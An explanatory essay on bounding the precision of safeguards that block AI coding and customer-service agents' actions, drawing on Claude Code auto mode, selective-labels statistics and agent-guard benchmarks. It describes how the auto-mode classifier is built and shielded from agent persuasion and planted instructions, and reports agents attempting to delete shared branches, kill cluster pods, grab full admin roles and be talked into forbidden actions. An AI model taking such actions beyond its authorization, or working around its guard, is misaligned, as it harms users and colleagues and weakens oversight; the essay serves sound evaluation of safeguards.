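# Bounding the precision of safeguards that block AI agent actions

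## What a block hides and what has to be estimated

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions on a computer, such as running commands, editing files and sending data over networks. Some of these actions do damage, so developers add a guard, an automated or human check that decides whether a proposed action runs.

Block precision is the share of a guard's blocked actions that would have been harmful if they had run. The guard's operator can read the blocked commands but cannot observe whether they would have caused harm, because they never ran. This makes block precision harder to measure than the precision of a spam filter, whose owner can open the spam folder and count the genuine messages. The guard's records alone do not determine block precision, but together with stated assumptions they give an interval for it. The methods for finding that interval come largely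 from econometrics and from research on decisions such as bail and lending.

### One blocked command

Programmers keep parallel versions of a code base in branches, some on their own machines and some on a server shared with colleagues. In a case Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user told the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to select branches by name, and issued a command to delete those that matched. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents this as a command that the product's guard would block, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

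Whether the deletion would have done harm depends on facts outside the command. It would have been harmless if the matching branches held only work already merged into the main version, but serious if one of them held the only copy of a colleague's unfinished work. Anthropic's incident log includes a deletion of remote branches that did go through, so an evaluator could inspect its consequences. When a guard blocks such a command, those consequences never occur, and the evaluator can't use them to learn whether the block prevented harm.

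Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* documents the format of the activity log that Claude Code can export. A "tool decision" event records the time, the tool, the decision (accept or reject) and its source. It also includes the text of the command if the operator has turned on an additional setting. A "tool result" event follows when an action finishes, and Claude Code emits none for a rejected call. The log for the branch deletion would therefore contain a rejected command and no result.

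Even for actions that ran, the log doesn't show whether they did harm. A tool result has a success field, but it records only whether the tool worked, so a deletion that wiped out a month of a colleague's work would count as a success. Evidence of harm has to come from elsewhere, such as incident reports or an audit. For blocked actions, the guard's list of denials adds the name of the rule that the action matched, such as "Data Exfiltration" or "Production Deploy", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode config*. The name indicates why the guard blocked the action, but not what that particular upload or deployment would have done.

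### How a current guard decides

The guard in this example is auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for new sessions on several paid plans from August 2026. Its blocks are common enough to be worth evaluating. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one classifier denial.

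Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out a fixed order of checks for every proposed action. The user's own rules come first and can allow the action, deny it or force a question to the user. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the working directory, then mostly go ahead without review. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. In the design Anthropic describes, a fast filter first outputs a single yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The classifier reasons through the same input at length and reaches a final verdict only if the filter flags the action. This second stage removes most of the filter's false alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through.

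The classifier mainly receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot use it to influence the classifier towards a bad decision. It also removes tool results, since an attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer route or asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, an interactive session returns to asking the user for approval.

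Many harmless actions in Claude Code never reach the classifier, so the share of harmless actions that get blocked will look smaller if the evaluator counts all of the agent's actions instead of only the reviewed ones. Block precision is not affected, because its denominator contains only blocks, but it does depend on which blocks are counted. Claude Code also refuses an action when the classifier returns no usable answer, and Anthropic notes that these refusals do not appear in the list of recent denials. They are blocks by the guard as a whole, though no model judged the action dangerous, so an evaluator has to state whether the count includes them.

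### Definitions, notation and an invented log

The notation follows *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022), which studies predictions about loans, pretrial release and medical tests. For each proposed action, D = 1 if the guard let it run and 0 if the guard blocked it. Y* = 1 if running the action would do harm and 0 if it would not. Y* has a value for every proposed action, including blocked ones. X stands for the action's recorded features, such as the tool, the command and the time.

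The evaluator observes Y = D × Y*. Y is 0 for an action that ran and did no harm, but it is also 0 for every blocked action, whatever that action would have done. In a spreadsheet built from a log, a zero in a blocked row is therefore a missing value, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the action was harmless.

Let N be the number of proposed actions and b the share of them that the guard blocks (the block rate). The quantities of interest are as follows.

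| Quantity | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Block precision | share of blocked actions that would have done harm | p = P(Y* = 1 given D = 0) |
| Executed harm rate | share of executed actions that did harm | e = P(Y* = 1 given D = 1) |
| Total harm rate | share of all proposed actions that would do harm if they ran | h = bp + (1 − b)e |
| Prevented harm | number of harmful actions that the guard blocked | N × b × p |
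| Residual harm | number of harmful actions that the guard let through | N × (1 − b) × e |
| Recall | share of harmful actions that the guard blocked | bp / h |
| Miss rate | share of harmful actions that the guard let through | (1 − b)e / h |
| False positive rate | share of harmless actions that the guard blocked | b(1 − p) / (1 − h) |

An evaluator with severity scores can add them up instead of counting actions, which makes prevented harm a total severity. Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both concern mistaken blocks. Precision is the fraction of blocked actions that were harmful, while the false positive rate is the fraction of harmless actions that the guard blocked. Anthropic reports false positive and miss rates for auto mode from sets of labelled actions, and neither rate measures precision.

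To illustrate the symbols with invented numbers, suppose agents proposed 100,000 actions. The guard blocked 1,000 and let 99,000 run, and 198 of those that ran did harm. Suppose also that the operator found all 198, which is optimistic.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed | 198 | 98,802 | 99,000 |
| Blocked | unknown | unknown | 1,000 |
| All proposed | unknown | unknown | 100,000 |

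The log gives a block rate of 1%, an executed harm rate of 0.2% and residual harm of 198 actions, but it does not give the precision, p. This is the only missing number the evaluator needs to calculate the total harm rate, prevented harm, recall, miss rate and false positive rate. A higher p means more prevented harm, higher recall and a lower false positive rate.

### What counts as harm, and compared with what

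For a blocked action, a workable definition of Y* is narrow. It is the outcome if this action had been executed at this step, with everything before it unchanged. The step matters because the same deletion might be harmless on Monday but ruinous on Tuesday, after a colleague has pushed new work to the branch. Retries complicate the comparison because an agent that is blocked may achieve the same result with another command, in which case the block did not prevent the harm.

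The evaluator must also separate harm from lack of permission. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user writes "cancel my job", and the agent searches a computing cluster, picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. Auto mode blocks the deletion because the job might belong to somebody else. If the agent had guessed right, Y* would be 0, but the block would still have been correct under the policy because the user never named that job.

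Such a block still seems to have been the right decision given the information the guard had. A reviewer can grade blocks by that standard from the transcript, without knowing what would have happened if the action had gone ahead. But these grades measure compliance with a policy, and a guard could score perfectly while preventing very little damage. Weighing the guard's benefits against the interruptions it causes requires knowing the share of blocks that averted harm.

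The evaluator also has to decide, before counting, whether certain outcomes are harms. For example, an agent might post a confidential script to a public site where no stranger ever reads it. The mathematics works whether or not this counts as harm, provided that the evaluator applies the same rule to executed and blocked actions.

Ordinary reporting can easily confuse a block with an averted harm. Anthropic lists three internal incidents that auto mode "prevented". In one, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs on a cluster) and had queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Few people would dispute that Y* = 1 there. In another, the agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Unless the excess permission itself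 counts as harm, damage would have required a later misuse or mistake, and nobody can say whether one would have followed. The inference that auto mode prevented harm may be sound in all three cases, but it remains an inference. Counting every block on a dashboard as a prevented incident amounts to assuming that p = 1.

### Selective labels

Researchers encountered this difficulty well before there were AI agents to safeguard, and *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) named it. Selective labels are outcome data that exist only for cases that an earlier decision let through. The paper's leading example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody can check whether the defendant would have failed to appear.

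The same problem arises in lending. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a microlending company that wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. The company had repayment data for the loans that the officers had approved. It had none for the applicants whom the officers had refused but the model would have approved, because they never received loans. For a guard, executing an action corresponds to granting the loan or release, and a harmful result corresponds to default or failure to appear.

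In medical testing, which Rambachan and colleagues treat in the same notation, an untested patient either has had a heart attack or has not, and later health records may reveal which. But a blocked deletion leaves no damage to discover, so the evaluator has to reason about an event that did not take place.

In the invented log, the 0.2% harm rate among executed actions is not a reasonable estimate of the rate among blocked ones, because a guard is meant to pick out actions that look dangerous rather than block at random. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), which extends the problem to models whose predictions change the population they are about, describes the equivalent approach, training on the accepted cases alone, as the naive solution.

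Adjusting for recorded features cannot correct for factors that were not recorded. D'Amour points out that human decision makers draw on "intangibles" that no database contains, whereas the inputs to an automated system are usually known exactly. An analyst can therefore usually adjust for everything an automated guard saw, but only if the data still include those inputs. Auto mode's classifier relies on the user's messages, and the export that Anthropic documents redacts the text of those messages by default. An analyst working from that export could see the delete command but not the vague request that made it objectionable. The request would then be an unmeasured confounder, because it affects both the blocking decision and the harm but is missing from the analyst's data.

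### Why a longer log does not help

Collecting more data gives better estimates of some of the unknowns. In the invented log, 198 of the 99,000 executed actions were harmful. If the actions were independent draws from a stable process, the 95% confidence interval for the executed harm rate would be about 0.17% to 0.23%. A log ten times as long, with the same proportions, would narrow it to about 0.19% to 0.21%. Actions within one session are rarely independent, so the real intervals would be wider, but they would also shrink as sessions accumulated. This uncertainty, which comes from seeing only some of the cases that the process generates, is called sampling error.

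A longer log does not improve an estimate of block precision, because the outcome of every blocked action is missing. With 10,000 blocked actions instead of 1,000, the evaluator would know the block rate more exactly but would know no more about what those actions would have done.

Econometricians separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces the separation to Tjalling Koopmans, who introduced the term identification in 1949. Koopmans proposed supposing that the analyst already knows the full probability distribution of everything observable, as if from endless observation. Any uncertainty that remains is an identification problem. For a guard, the analyst would know exactly what b and e are and how both vary with X, but would have learned nothing about Y* among the blocked actions.

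A quantity is partially identified when the data and the stated assumptions leave more than one value possible. Partial identification is the work of finding the range of those values. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes identification as a matter of degree rather than a binary event. Unlike the width of a confidence interval, the width of this range reflects missing knowledge about the blocked actions, and it would stay the same however long the log ran. A real evaluation has both kinds of uncertainty, because an analyst must estimate the ends of the range from a finite log.

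Some researchers dislike reporting a range and add assumptions until they get a single number. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls the result "incredible certitude" when the assumptions lack support, and counts "wishful extrapolation" among the practices that lead to it. Assuming that blocked actions resemble executed ones would be a fair example. Evaluators can still legitimately narrow the range with assumptions that they state and can defend. The alternative is to gather evidence about the blocked actions themselves.

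## What the log alone can establish

An evaluator can calculate some things from the log without assuming anything about the blocked actions. The calculation starts from the law of total probability. The rate of harm among all proposed actions is an average of the rates among executed and blocked actions, weighted by the share of actions in each group:

P(Y* = 1) = P(Y* = 1 given D = 1) × P(D = 1) + P(Y* = 1 given D = 0) × P(D = 0)

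In the shorter notation, h = (1 − b)e + bp. The evaluator can read b off the log, and can work out e if somebody has checked the executed actions for harm. The log contains no information about p. But p is a share, so it must lie between 0 and 1, and substituting those two extremes gives

(1 − b)e ≤ h ≤ (1 − b)e + b

These are the worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds. The lower bound applies if every block was a mistake, and the upper bound applies if every block averted a harm. In the invented log they are 0.198% and 1.198%, so the interval's width equals the block rate, one percentage point. Each value in the interval corresponds to a possible value of p, so the log alone can't justify a narrower interval.

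Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, derived the bounds for data with missing outcomes and applied them to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 men in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later to learn how many had a home. They found 64 of the men, and 21 of those had one. The rate for all 106 men was therefore between 20% (21 in 106), if none of the 42 missing men had a home, and 59% (63 in 106), if all of them did. The interval for women was wider, 10% to 65%, because the researchers had lost touch with more than half of the 31 women they first interviewed.

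For a yes-or-no outcome, the interval's width depends only on the share of outcomes that are missing. An operator whose guard blocks 1% of actions therefore knows in advance that a full check of the executed actions will leave an interval one percentage point wide. A stricter or looser definition of harm would move the interval without changing its width. Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, applied the same reasoning to medical and social treatments, where an analyst sees each person's outcome only under the treatment they received. If execution is the treatment, h is the harm rate the operator would see with the guard off, provided the agents kept proposing the same actions.

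Block precision, however, is a rate among blocked actions only, and the outcome is missing for every one of them, so the same formula gives an interval from 0 to 1. The Minneapolis researchers would have gotten the same interval if they had asked what share of the 42 men they could not find had a home.

The bounds also require an outcome with a known minimum and maximum. A binary outcome, such as harmful or harmless, meets this requirement, but money lost may have no maximum, in which case the total loss has no upper bound.

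Sampling error is easy to add because both ends of the interval are ordinary proportions. The lower end is the share of proposed actions that ran and did harm, and the upper end adds the share the guard blocked. If the actions were independent draws, a 95% margin at each end would widen the interval to about 0.17% to 1.27%.

### One unknown number

Let k be the number of harmful actions among the 1,000 that the guard blocked in the invented log. Without further evidence, k can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000. Every quantity the evaluator wants can be calculated from k and numbers already in the log.

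| Harmful blocks | Block precision | All harmful attempts | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | k / 1,000 | 198 + k | k / (k + 198) | (1,000 − k) / (99,802 − k) |
| 0 | 0% | 198 | 0% | 1.002% |
| 100 | 10% | 298 | 33.6% | 0.903% |
| 198 | 19.8% | 396 | 50% | 0.805% |
| 500 | 50% | 698 | 71.6% | 0.504% |
| 900 | 90% | 1,098 | 82.0% | 0.101% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,198 | 83.5% | 0% |

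The 99,802 in the last formula is the 98,802 harmless actions that ran plus the 1,000 blocked ones. Subtracting k gives the total number of harmless actions.

Recall cannot exceed 83.5%, because the guard let 198 harmful actions through and stopped at most 1,000. The false positive rate cannot exceed 1.002%, however many of the blocks were right. An operator could therefore publish that limit and be certain of it without knowing what any blocked action would have done.

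The false positive rate has a narrow range because its denominator is all harmless actions, and the log contains 98,802 harmless actions that ran. Even if all 1,000 blocks were mistaken, the rate would be only slightly above 1%. In general, its upper bound is b / (1 − (1 − b)e), where b is the block rate and e is the share of executed actions that were harmful. This bound is close to b when e is small. Precision is the share of the 1,000 blocked actions that would have caused harm, and the log contains no observed outcomes for those actions.

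The upper bound on the false positive rate is higher if the evaluator counts only the actions that the guard's classifier reviewed. Suppose 90,000 of the harmless actions were reads and small edits that the classifier never reviewed. Among the other 10,000 actions, the false positive rate could be as high as 1,000 / 9,802, or 10.2%.

A small false positive rate is therefore poor evidence of high precision. In the table, a change of about 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate goes with a change of about ten percentage points in precision. To infer precision from the false positive rate, an evaluator would have to know that rate on this same stream of actions to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

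### Why the metrics belong on one curve

An evaluator should report the possible combinations of precision, recall and false positive rate as a single curve, with k varying along it. These combinations are the rows of the table and the values between them. Separate intervals would be correct, with precision from 0 to 100%, recall from 0 to 83.5% and the false positive rate from 0 to 1.002%. But a reader might then think 90% precision and 20% recall could occur together, since each number lies inside its interval. In this log, recall of 20% requires about 50 harmful blocks, which means precision of about 5%.

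The curve also lets us check claims about recall against claims about precision. Anyone who claims that this guard stops at least 80% of harmful actions is also claiming that k is at least 792, and therefore that precision is at least 79.2%. Recall of 90% would require 1,782 blocks of harmful actions, which is more blocks than the guard made, so the log rules out that claim.

No log could refute a claim that a safeguard has 90% precision, because that claim concerns only the missing outcomes of blocked actions. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, distinguishes assumptions about missing outcomes, which the data can never contradict, from assumptions about the whole population, which they sometimes can. An example of the second kind is the claim that only 0.1% of all proposed actions are harmful, which is false here because 0.198% of them ran and did harm.

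Rambachan and colleagues show that, for a predictive algorithm, the bounds on recall and on the false positive rate can be found by solving linear-fractional programs, which maximize or minimize a ratio of two linear expressions. The bounds are easy to find when there is only one unknown. In the invented log, recall only rises as k rises and the false positive rate only falls, so the extremes occur at k = 0 and k = 1,000. An evaluator who places different limits on different kinds of blocked action has several unknowns and may need a computer to find the bounds.

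### Splitting the log by recorded features

An evaluator might try to narrow the range for precision by grouping actions by recorded features, such as the tool used, and analyzing each group separately. Suppose the invented log divides into shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system, and everything else.

| | Proposed | Blocked | Ran and did harm | Total harm rate | Block precision |
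|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 40,000 | 900 | 180 | 0.45% to 2.70% | 0 to 100% |
| Other actions | 60,000 | 100 | 18 | 0.03% to 0.20% | 0 to 100% |
| All actions | 100,000 | 1,000 | 198 | 0.198% to 1.198% | 0 to 100% |

The split establishes that agents attempt harmful shell commands at a higher rate than other harmful actions, whatever the blocked actions would have done, because the lowest possible rate for shell commands is above the highest possible rate for the rest. The gap is between 0.25 and 2.67 percentage points.

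Splitting the blocks into shell commands and other actions does not narrow the bounds on precision. Outcomes are missing for all 900 blocked shell commands and all 100 other blocks, so each group's precision can be anything from 0 to 100%. Combining the groups again gives a range of 0 to 1,000 harmful blocks, so the bounds on the overall harm rate do not change. A finer split would not help either, since even a group with one blocked command could have a precision of either 0 or 100%, and the log would not show which. Manski makes the general point that observing an extra variable helps to identify a distribution with missing outcomes only in combination with an assumption.

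The most common such assumption is that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that within each recorded kind of action, blocked actions would have done harm as often as executed ones did. Shell commands that ran did harm 0.46% of the time, so about four of the 900 blocked shell commands would have been harmful, along with almost none of the 100 other blocked actions. Precision would then be about 0.4%, or 0.2% if actions are not separated by kind.

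Both figures are exact, but neither is very reliable, because they depend on the assumption that the guard is no better than chance at telling harmful actions from harmless ones of the same recorded kind. The log can't disprove this assumption, since the data are as compatible with four harmful blocks as with 900.

A split can also help under weaker assumptions. Manski describes three clinicians whose separate records bound their patients' chance of survival under some treatment at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. If the chance is the same for all three clinicians' patients, it must lie in all three intervals, which puts it between 50% and 60%. Similarly, an evaluator of guards might assume that two teams' agents attempt harmful actions equally often, although one team's guard is stricter. The evaluator could not assume that harmful attempts are equally common among shell commands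 and other actions, because their intervals do not overlap.

### POLAR's 1,745 blocks

One real example is *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a guard for customer service agents that blocks actions it cannot find a way to undo. Before an agent changes a record, POLAR checks a hand-written description of which operations reverse which others against the current state of the database. It gives any sequence of reversing steps a score from 0 to 1, based on the weakest step. The version tested blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

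The researchers ran POLAR with six language models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks, and counted 1,745 blocks. In 910 cases, POLAR had found no way to reverse the action. In another 833, the action would have had an effect outside the system, such as sending a message. In the remaining two, the search went too deep. Retail accounted for 662 blocks, airlines for 569 and telecom for 514.

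These counts show where the guard intervenes, but not how often it was right to intervene. An irreversible action may be exactly what the customer wants. The most frequent entry in Kang and colleagues' list of blocked operations is the return of delivered goods, which POLAR blocked 150 times for a single model. They note that such calls can be legitimate requests. They also state that nobody labelled the blocks as harmful or benign, so the log cannot establish the rate of false vetoes or the harm prevented.

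From the log alone, the number of harmful actions among the 1,745 blocks could be anywhere from 0 to 1,745. Breaking the blocks down by domain doesn't narrow this range, because the bounds are 0 to 662 for retail, 0 to 569 for airlines and 0 to 514 for telecom, which add up to 0 to 1,745. Breaking them down by reason doesn't narrow it either.

POLAR's evaluation also lacks harm labels for the actions that went ahead, which the invented log has. The one-point interval for the total harm rate assumed that the operator had found every harmful action that ran. If the operator had checked only 90,000 of the 99,000 executed actions and found the same 198 harmful ones, a tenth of all outcomes would be missing, including those of the blocked actions. The total harm rate could then be anywhere from 0.198% to 10.198%. With no labels at all, it could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

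The researchers also measured the reward that the benchmark gives for completing a task correctly. With POLAR in place, the average reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks. These gains alone do not establish that the airline blocks stopped harmful mistakes.

But a further test weakens that inference. The researchers restricted POLAR to exact reversals. The airline tasks have none, so it refused almost every attempt to change a record. For the one model tested, this raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A guard can therefore raise the reward by a similar amount without telling harmful actions from harmless ones, which makes the reward a poor substitute for precision. The results do not show that blanket refusal is better, because they came from separate runs with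 overlapping margins of error.

### The objection that the bounds are useless

Readers may complain that a calculation is pointless if it yields an interval from 0 to 100%. Statisticians made a similar complaint long ago. Manski reports that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but that Cochran later played it down because the resulting values were too large to be useful. Okumura and Usui (2014), who use bounds to estimate the effect of schooling on earnings, combine two assumptions because either alone leaves the bounds "too wide" for many purposes.

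The econometrician Jerry Hausman raised a more practical objection when Manski presented his early results at a conference in 1988: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, replies that most people make sensible probabilistic predictions when researchers ask them to, and that policy makers are unlikely to be less capable.

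One of his examples supports him. In 2010 the Congressional Budget Office told Congress that a health care law would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, with no margin of error. For the following decade, the same letter gave a range of a quarter to a half of one percent of national income. Evidently the office could also have given Congress a range for the first decade, since that forecast was uncertain too.

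Manski's main reply is that the assumptions an analyst adds to narrow an interval also make the conclusion harder to believe, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He therefore recommends starting with what the data show on their own, which people can accept even if they disagree about the assumptions, and then adding assumptions to see what each one contributes. If the interval is still wide after all the defensible assumptions have been added, the researcher should accept that the evidence does not support a stronger conclusion.

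The alternative is an argument that evidence cannot settle. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) describes "forensic" social science, in which researchers argue about how to interpret the same data because they start from different assumptions. Similarly, a guard's vendor might put its precision at 90% while a frustrated user puts it at 10%, and both could cite the invented log because it is consistent with either figure.

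The log bounds some quantities much more tightly than others. In 1988 Manski dismissed the conventional wisdom that bounds are rarely informative, and he was right for the total harm rate, whose possible range the log cuts from 100 percentage points to one. The 83.5% ceiling on recall is also useful. Cochran's complaint is fair for block precision, because the log doesn't narrow its possible range of 0 to 100% at all.

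An evaluator who narrows the possible range of precision to a single figure, such as 90%, should be able to say whether that figure rests on an assumption or on new evidence about what some of the blocked actions would have done. Manski's law provides no way to measure how believable an assumption is, and he concedes that credibility is subjective. Two careful evaluators may therefore still reach different intervals, but they will be able to trace the difference to a particular assumption.

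## Settling the outcomes of some blocked actions

Evaluators usually gather evidence about blocked actions one block at a time. They might run a blocked deletion in a copy of the server to see what it destroys, or ask the engineer who owns the branches it would have deleted. A block is settled once the evaluator knows whether it was correct.

Suppose a guard made n blocks and the evaluator has settled m of them, of which j would have done harm. The other n − m blocks might all be harmless or all harmful, so block precision lies in the range

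j / n ≤ p ≤ (j + n − m) / n

In the invented log, suppose the evaluator settles 400 of the 1,000 blocks and finds that 240 of those actions would have done harm. Then between 240 and 840 of all the blocked actions would have done harm, so precision is between 24% and 84%. The width of that range again equals the share of missing outcomes, so settling another 100 blocks would narrow it by ten percentage points, whatever their outcomes. Recall, which could have been anything up to 83.5%, is now between 54.8% and 80.9%, and the false positive rate is between 0.16% and 0.76%.

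This interval is wide, but it still rules out both the vendor's estimate of 90% precision and the user's estimate of 10%. If precision were 90%, at most 100 blocks would be harmless, and the evaluator has found 160. At most 100 would be harmful if it were 10%, and the evaluator has found 240. Someone who only wanted to test the vendor's claim could look for harmless blocks and stop after finding 101. This targeted search would not invalidate the result, because the bounds hold however the evaluator chose the blocks.

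### What random choice adds

The worst-case bounds allow for the possibility that the 600 unsettled blocks are nothing like the 400 settled ones. If the evaluator draws the 400 at random from the full list, a large difference between the two groups becomes very unlikely. The 60% harmful share in the sample is then a fair estimate of precision, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) × √(600 / 999) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

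The second square root is the finite-population correction. It brings the margin down from 4.8 points because the evaluator has already settled 40% of the blocks. Precision is therefore about 56% to 64%.

If the evaluator picks the blocks to settle at random, sampling error replaces the uncertainty about the unsettled blocks, and far fewer blocks are needed to reduce it. A random sample of 100 blocks with the same 60% result would have a margin of about 9 points, for an interval 18 points wide. Without random choice, the evaluator would have to settle about 820 blocks to get an interval that narrow. However, the worst-case interval is certain to contain the true precision if the labels are right, while a 95% interval from a random sample misses it about one time in 20.

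The margin does not depend on how the agents behave, because the randomness comes from the evaluator's draw. It therefore remains valid even though blocks from the same session often resemble each other. The margin applies only to precision among these 1,000 blocks. To predict next month's precision, the evaluator should drop the finite-population correction and allow for the resemblance within sessions.

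An evaluator can sample different kinds of blocks at different rates. For example, they could settle every blocked production deployment and a random one in ten blocked file edits, then count each settled edit ten times. The estimate remains sound as long as every block had a known chance of selection above zero.

In practice, the evaluator won't be able to settle some of the selected blocks. Suppose the evaluator draws 400 blocked actions but cannot reconstruct the circumstances of 40, and 216 of the other 360 were harmful. Dropping the 40 gives 60% again, but this assumes they were harmful as often as the rest. Without that assumption, the harmful share of the sample is between 54% (if none of the 40 were harmful) and 64% (if all were), and sampling error widens the range to about 50% to 68%.

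Evaluators therefore need a category for blocks they could not settle. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its benchmark of long agent conversations. It labels a refusal correct or excessive depending on whether the policy permitted the action, and uses "indeterminate" only for runs that a tool failure or interruption left without a conclusive outcome.

### Why reviewed blocks are a poor sample

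Most operators have already settled the outcomes of some blocks, but those blocks are not a random sample. Security staff investigate the blocks that look most alarming, while users complain about or override the ones they feel sure were mistaken. The share of harmful actions among these blocks can therefore be much higher or lower than the guard's precision.

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 blocks were harmful, and security staff reviewed 60% of the harmful blocks but only about 27% of the harmless ones. They would settle 240 harmful blocks and 160 harmless ones. Now suppose 800 blocks were harmful, and complaints led staff to review 80% of the harmless blocks but only 30% of the harmful ones. They would settle the same numbers of each. In both cases, 60% of the reviewed blocks were harmful, but the safeguard's precision was 40% in the first case and 80% in the second.

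*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) gives the general rule for patients whom doctors select for a diagnostic test. Applied to blocks, the odds of harm among reviewed blocks equal the odds among all blocks, multiplied by the ratio of the review rate for harmful blocks to the rate for harmless ones. In the first example, the odds among all blocks are 400 to 600 and harmful blocks are 2.25 times as likely to be reviewed, so the odds among reviewed blocks are 1.5 to 1, meaning 60% of them are harmful.

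Their study concerns acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm it with an invasive test. They decide whom to test based on symptoms, blood results and the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A patient with a normal-looking ECG who still gets the test probably had some other worrying sign. Among patients with the same ECG, those who get the test are therefore sicker than those who don't.

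Schubert and colleagues trained three models on the ECGs of tested patients to predict who would need a procedure to restore blood flow. A model's score is how often it ranks a patient with the outcome above a patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients but 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing, among untested patients, for whom the outcome was a major cardiac event within 30 days. Some of the drop may come from the change of outcome, but the result still suggests that a model trained on reviewed blocks may be unreliable for labeling the unreviewed ones.

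In diagnostic testing, medical statisticians call the problem of selective labels "verification bias", and Schubert and colleagues cite a 1983 paper on it by Begg and Greenes. A doctor who sends only patients with a positive first test for a biopsy learns how many positives were correct but not how many cases the first test missed. A guard's operator has the opposite problem. Blocked actions correspond to positive results and actions that ran to negative ones, so the operator can learn how many harmful actions the guard missed but not how many of its blocks were correct.

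If reviewers chose which blocks to review using only features in the log, the evaluator can correct for their choices. Suppose that staff reviewed 300 of the 900 blocked shell commands and found 160 harmful, and reviewed all 100 other blocks and found 80 harmful. Applying the harmful share of the reviewed shell commands to all 900 gives an estimated 480 harmful ones, for a total of 560 and a precision of 56%, compared with 60% among the reviewed blocks alone. If reviewers' choices also depended on something unrecorded, such as a phone call from a worried colleague, the evaluator can only conclude that precision is between 24% and 84%.

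However the reviewers chose the first 400 blocks, an evaluator can still use those labels by adding a random sample of the unreviewed blocks. The evaluator keeps the 240 blocks already found harmful and reviews 100 drawn at random from the other 600. If 30 of those are harmful, the 600 contain about 180 harmful blocks, and precision across all 1,000 is about 42%, plus or minus 5 points.

### Harm, broken rules and missing authorization

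So far, a block has counted as settled when the evaluator knows what harm the action would have caused. Many available labels record something else, such as whether the action broke a rule or whether the user had authorized it.

Running the action in a copy of the environment comes closest to measuring harm. The copy has to match the state at the moment of the block, including colleagues' unmerged work, and the evaluator also has to look for effects outside the copy. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop in which attackers try to talk a customer service agent into forbidden actions. The agent can send password-reset links. Sending one to an attacker's address endangers the account but doesn't change the shop's database, so comparing databases alone would miss the harm. The benchmark therefore also counts forbidden calls as failures.

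A replay can also start from actions that ran and check which of them a guard would have blocked. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) did this in *LeanGuard* for a guard that checks tool calls against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They applied the rules to every call in 1,390 customer service episodes that five models had completed without a guard. Because nothing had stopped these calls, the researchers could see which had taken effect.

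| Reason the call broke the rules | Calls | Executed and changed state |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed, or used a tool the agent did not have | 312 | 0 |
| Wrong for the current state, such as cancelling a departed flight | 36 | 14 |
| Missing an earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 187 | 17 |
| Lacked authority | 13 | 0 |
| Prohibited outright | 40 | 3 |

The calls add up to 588, with some counted twice, but only 33 distinct calls changed anything. If the guard had blocked exactly the calls in this total, every block would have been correct under its rules, but only about one in 18 would have prevented a change to the data. The 33 are a lower bound, because Sankar and colleagues could not check afterwards whether customers had consented. State changes are also an imperfect measure of harm. A change that breaks a rule may hurt nobody, and an agent that reads out another customer's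 records does harm without changing them.

Unguarded episodes are a good guide to guarded ones only up to the first call that the guard would have stopped, since an agent behaves differently after a block. In a second benchmark, which tests agents against attacks, Sankar and colleagues dealt with this by starting guarded and unguarded runs from the same saved state and having the models always choose the most likely next word. In 82.8% of pairs, the two runs matched exactly up to the first call that LeanGuard would stop, after which the unguarded run continued without the block. An evaluator could use such pairs to observe the outcome of the blocked call, which the guard's log does not record. Sankar and colleagues report which rules these first calls broke, but not how much harm each did.

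Authorization is easier to label because an evaluator can list the permitted calls for each task in advance. Hashemi Rad and colleagues did this for two guards, which they tested with six models on 1,242 ordinary conversations each. Tool-Guard applies fixed checks to the proposed call and the shop's database, while Policy-Guard has a language model read the policy and the conversation.

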